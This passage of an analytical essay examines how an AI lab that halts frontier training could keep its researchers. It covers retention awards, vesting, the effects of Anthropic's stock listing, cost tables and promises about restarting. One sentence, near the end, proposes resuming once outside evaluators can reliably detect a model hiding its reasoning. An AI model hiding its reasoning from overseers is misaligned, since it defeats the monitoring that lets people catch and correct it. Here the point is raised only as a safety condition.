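Suppose 14 of a lab's 20 pretraining leads left, as in the worse outcome of the threshold example. Their departure might do the lab little harm during the halt, because there would be no frontier run for them to manage. The lab would still need some of the remaining six to answer safety researchers' questions about how its existing models were trained.

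Losing security staff would be much more serious. A lab that halted because its newest model was dangerous would still have the weights, and a thief who copied them could use the model without the lab's safeguards. The lab would also need evaluators to work out what its models could do, engineers to contain its agents, and inference engineers to keep its products running, since revenue from those products would pay everyone's salaries.

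Security and evaluation staff have good outside options, because labs that kept training would need them too. But a halt would take away little of their work. Anthropic has moved RL, pretraining and inference staff into alignment and security, which suggests that some of a halted lab's engineers could fill its new vacancies. A pretraining engineer who knows how to keep a large cluster running might learn to secure one fairly quickly.

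### What it would cost to start again

The departures would probably hurt most when the lab tried to resume. Researchers routinely pause a run for a few days to diagnose problems, as Chen told Kantrowitz, but frontier training changes a lot during a halt of a year or two.

Old code would not be enough to restart frontier training. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained it on exactly the software it had used for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than any single cluster could provide, so OpenAI had to learn to train across several. A lab that restarted after two years would face a similar jump, possibly on chips that none of its staff had used for a large run.

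OpenAI's experience in 2025 gives a rough lower limit for how long a restart would take, because OpenAI had never stopped pretraining and still had experienced people and recent runs to learn from. Chen told Core Memory that the company had spent the previous half year "building that muscle of pre-training" and assembling a very strong team. He was confident that it could by then compete with Gemini 3 in pretraining, though an executive would be unlikely to admit otherwise a few days after a rival's successful launch.

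Meta's roughly 15 months is probably a better guide for a lab that had lost most of its pretraining leads. Meta had money, chips and many recruits, but it was still behind the leaders. A restarting lab might therefore need six to 18 months to train a competitive model, on top of the time it had spent halted.

The lab could try to hire people back from the labs that had continued frontier training. By then it would be the weaker employer, and analysts who moved to weaker firms suffered the largest drops in performance. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, a study of the same kind of analysts, those who moved with teammates showed no significant decline. So the lab would do better to rehire a whole group than one famous person, although a group that had settled at a rival might be very expensive to move.

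AI could shorten the restart or lengthen it. In TasteVal, the best models' efficiency in using computing had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, rivals' newest agents would be about 16 times as efficient as those the halted lab had when it stopped. The quality of the models' final results doubled only about every 15 months, and a year of growth at that rate would put rivals ahead by a factor of about 1.8. TasteVal's single-chip tests may not predict either figure for frontier research. The halted lab could also rent rivals' public models to help it catch up, if the rivals were willing to sell access.

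How much these delays matter depends on what the halt was for. If the lab planned to resume once it had solved a safety problem, taking another year to catch up could leave less careful companies in the lead just when it had a safer method to offer. If it wanted to stop frontier training permanently, losing the ability to return would do it little harm, and might even reassure outsiders who suspected that it would restart when its investors complained.

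## What could a halting lab do to keep its people?

A lab that hoped to resume frontier training would want to keep the people it would need then, even if some of them had little to do in the meantime. The simplest way to keep them is to pay them to wait.

### Bonuses and vesting rules

OpenAI tried to keep its staff with special awards in August 2025, a few weeks after Meta's hiring drive. The Verge reported that the awards would go to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of the company. The most sought-after researchers were due several million dollars each, and engineers typically hundreds of thousands. OpenAI spread the payments over two years, in cash, shares or a mix, so anyone who resigned early would presumably lose the rest. The average award was probably less than $1 million, which would put the total below $1 billion.

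It is hard to tell whether the awards kept anyone. OpenAI lost at least 11 senior people between April and mid-July 2026, while payments were still due. But some were business executives who may never have had an award, and more researchers might have left without the money.

Better evidence comes from 2005, when more than 700 US companies let executives' stock options vest early to avoid an accounting charge. The finance scholars Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner found in 2018 that chief executives' voluntary departure rate rose from 6% to 19% once they could leave and keep their options. That is a large effect, though pretraining engineers may respond differently.

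OpenAI has since loosened its vesting rules. New employees once had to stay for a year before any of their shares vested. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it that December, according to The Wall Street Journal. The change helps with recruiting, because people can join without worrying that they will be fired before they own any shares. But someone who dislikes the job can now leave after three months with three months' worth of shares. Some people leave despite a waiting period. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested.

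A halted lab could drop the waiting period for new safety recruits and give its pretraining leads awards that pay out mostly at the end. An award that pays everything after two years gives them a strong reason to stay until then but no reason to stay longer, so the lab would need to add a new award each year, well before the old one ran out.

### Should a lab match rivals' offers?

Anthropic refused to match outside offers in 2025, partly because Dario Amodei thought it unfair to staff whom rivals had not approached. He told the *Big Technology* podcast that July that the company gives each recruit a level and doesn't negotiate it. Xinzhiyuan reports that he also thought matching would damage the company's culture, and that he would rather let someone leave.

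Refusing to match outside offers also helps protect a lab's methods. If a lab matches offers, the quickest way to get a raise is to interview at a rival, and researchers can give away methods in those interviews. But Anthropic refused to match in 2025, when its shares were rising fast, and the policy would be much riskier at a lab whose shares had just fallen 30%.

One compromise is to announce the same retention award for everyone in certain roles, such as pretraining and large-scale infrastructure engineering, before rivals make offers. The lab would overpay people who would have stayed anyway, but nobody in those roles would need an outside offer to get the money.

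### How the stock market listing affects Anthropic's staff

Employees of a private company can usually turn shares into cash only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI's current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes similar plans at Anthropic. These sales let people pay off a mortgage without resigning, and since the company decides who can take part, the prospect of another sale gives them a reason to stay. But a sale can also give people enough money to leave, as xAI's account of Xuechen Li's exit suggests.

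Since November 2026, Anthropic's staff have been able to sell on the stock market, subject to a lock-up, which is an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the schedule from the prospectus:

| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
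| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million more |
| January 5, 2027 | Another 303 million |
| January 19 | Another 353 million |
| February 2 | Another 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Another 1.7 billion |
| Later | More in stages after each earnings report, until the lock-up ends |

The first release of shares was worth up to about $31 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The releases from December to February seem mainly for other shareholders, so most staff will have to wait for the annual results to sell much more.

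The lock-up does little to keep people at Anthropic. It applies to former employees as well as current ones, so resigning doesn't change when someone can sell vested shares.

Anthropic's listing makes new grants easier to value, because an employee can compare $20 million of Anthropic shares directly with $20 million of Meta's. Before, employees had to guess what their private shares would be worth and when they could sell them. But bad news now lowers the share price immediately, whereas a private company's official valuation might not change for months after it stopped training. Even without a halt, Anthropic's shares fell 21%, from $111.50 at the open on their first day to $88.30 at the close on their second.

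The listing could also make staff more willing to accept a halt. In *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, Pau notes that shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it went public, which hurt employees who had held on to them. That gives Anthropic's employees a good reason to sell some shares as soon as they can. Someone who has sold half would lose less from a halt than someone who still holds everything, and would have less reason to campaign against it.

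Extra money may not persuade the longest-serving people, who are already rich. Some of them might care more about how much they can give away. Anthropic already matches employees' donations, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the program accounted for $2.0 billion of charges in the third quarter. A halted lab could offer a more generous match to people who stayed.

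### The bill for 200 key researchers

Suppose a lab of Anthropic's size wanted to keep 200 people, including its 20 pretraining leads. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's spending on computing for the first half of the year, which doubles to $17.9 billion for a full year. This is surely an underestimate, because Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts alone in the third quarter, but it is enough for a cautious comparison.

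The cheapest plan is based on the earlier example, in which a rival offered $40 million and the lab's shares fell by 30%. The pretraining lead needed about $14 million to stay, and the efficiency researcher needed about $4 million.

| Plan | Cost over four years | Cost per year | Share of yearly computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 million for each of 20 leads, $4 million for each of the other 180 | $1.0 billion | $250 million | 1.4% |
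| $20 million for each of the 200 | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 5.6% |
| $300 million for each of 20 leads, $20 million for each of the other 180 | $9.6 billion | $2.4 billion | 13% |
| Making up a 30% fall in every employee's unvested restricted units | $26 billion | $6.4 billion | 36% |

Under the third plan, the lab would pay the leads as much as the largest package WIRED described in 2025. That is probably more than it would need to pay, because the leads would also keep their unvested shares. A lab with Anthropic's savings could still afford it.

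The last plan comes closest to Amodei's idea of fairness, but it costs more than six times as much as giving $20 million to each of the 200. The cheaper plans would make some colleagues resentful. According to Xinzhiyuan, a senior software engineer at Anthropic gets a package of about $562,000 a year. A $20 million award would pay nine times that every year, on top of normal pay. A lab that gave such awards to its pretraining leads but not its security engineers might lose the security engineers, whom it would need more during the halt.

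A halt would free some money to keep staff. Rijo reports that short-term computing costs Anthropic significantly more than its multi-year contracts do, so a halted lab could let the short-term contracts expire first. Its multi-year contracts would be harder to cut. If the lab didn't need the short-term chips to serve customers, one quarter of the spending on them would pay for the whole $4 billion plan.

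Paying the awards in shares would take less cash but do much less to keep researchers during a halt. If a researcher received 241,000 restricted units at $83 each, worth $20 million, and the halt then pushed the price down by 30%, the award would be worth $14 million, while a rival's cash offer would be unchanged.

If the lab made the award after the price fell, $20 million would buy about 344,000 units at $58.10. Those units would be worth nearly $29 million if training resumed and the price recovered, so staff would have a reason to wait. But the lab's most important staff would also have a reason to press for an early restart. In an open-ended halt the price might never recover, and each new award would need more shares to be worth the same amount.

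So the lab should probably pay most of the awards in cash, for as long as its savings lasted.

### Other work for training staff

A halted lab would have to find other work for everyone who ran its largest training runs, as Anthropic did for some of its training staff in 2026. If that work were in security, some of them would find it dull.

Small training runs can be interesting and useful for safety. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text about dangerous biology from the data. The models were much harder to retrain on dangerous biology. Experiments like this need people who understand pretraining but don't need a frontier cluster. Work on efficiency would keep more people happy, if the lab accepted that the same work could also make the next frontier model cheaper to train.

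A halted lab could also promise its researchers more computing power than they had before. Reserving 5% of Anthropic's computing for the 200 would be worth about $900 million a year, or $4.5 million per researcher. Most of that would cost the lab little extra if it already had to pay for the chips under long-term contracts. At a rival, many of the chips researchers wanted would be needed for the next big training run.

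Researchers might not believe a halted lab's promise of computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the fifth of computing power the company had promised it, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. A halted lab would do better to give researchers control of a fixed set of chips than to promise them a percentage.

American nuclear weapons laboratories have faced a similar problem since 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests and weapons designers lost the experiments they cared about most. The government then spent roughly $4.5 billion a year on supercomputers, giant lasers and other equipment for studying weapons without exploding them, partly to attract and keep good scientists.

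The laboratories survived, but they could still lose their skills. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and argued that their tacit knowledge could disappear if they retired without training successors through real tests. A lab might similarly keep a pretraining lead on the payroll for five years and find that the lead's experience was out of date. The designers also had few other employers bidding for them, so their case provides little evidence about whether good equipment can compete with a $40 million offer.

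### Promises about restarting

A lab that halts without setting a restart date could still publish the conditions for starting again. The pretraining lead in the earlier example would lose access to large runs worth $10 million if the halt never ended, but only $2.5 million if it lasted a year. If the published conditions convinced the lead that the halt would last a year rather than forever, they would be worth as much to the lead as a $7.5 million bonus. Bonuses of that size for 20 leads would total $150 million, while publishing the conditions would cost almost nothing.

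The conditions for resuming training would have to be specific enough for someone outside the company to check. OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the decision entirely to OpenAI. A better condition might be that outside evaluators agree the lab can reliably detect a model that is hiding its reasoning. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, and people in that role could judge whether the lab had met the condition.

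But if nobody knew how to solve the safety problem, the lab couldn't honestly tell its staff to expect a one-year halt. Staff would also remember that Anthropic replaced its 2023 commitment to pause when it became inconvenient.

Giving staff a say in the decision might also help. The economist Richard Freeman found in 1980 that unionized American workers quit less often than similar workers without a union, even at the same pay, perhaps because they could complain and be heard. AI researchers are very different from those workers, but they too might be more patient with a decision they helped make.

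Anthropic already gives staff other than the founders votes on certain limited matters, through a special class of shares created in its *Form S-1* (2026). An independent trust chooses most of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If the trust's directors insisted on a halt that the founders opposed, employees might be able to decide the matter.

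A binding vote could also end the halt, because most employees own shares that would probably rise in value if training resumed. To earn its staff's trust and make the halt last, a lab might show them the evidence of danger and hold an advisory vote.

The lab could also promise that people who stay will lead the next large run. This would appeal to ambitious junior researchers, who might wait years for the same chance at a rival. To make the promise believable, the lab could write it into their contracts and owe them a large payment if it gave the job to someone else. Most current leads would value the promise much less, because they have already run large jobs. A lead who valued running the next frontier model at $10 million, but saw only a one-in-four chance that the lab would ever train it, would value the promise at $2.5 million, while a rival could offer the same job immediately.
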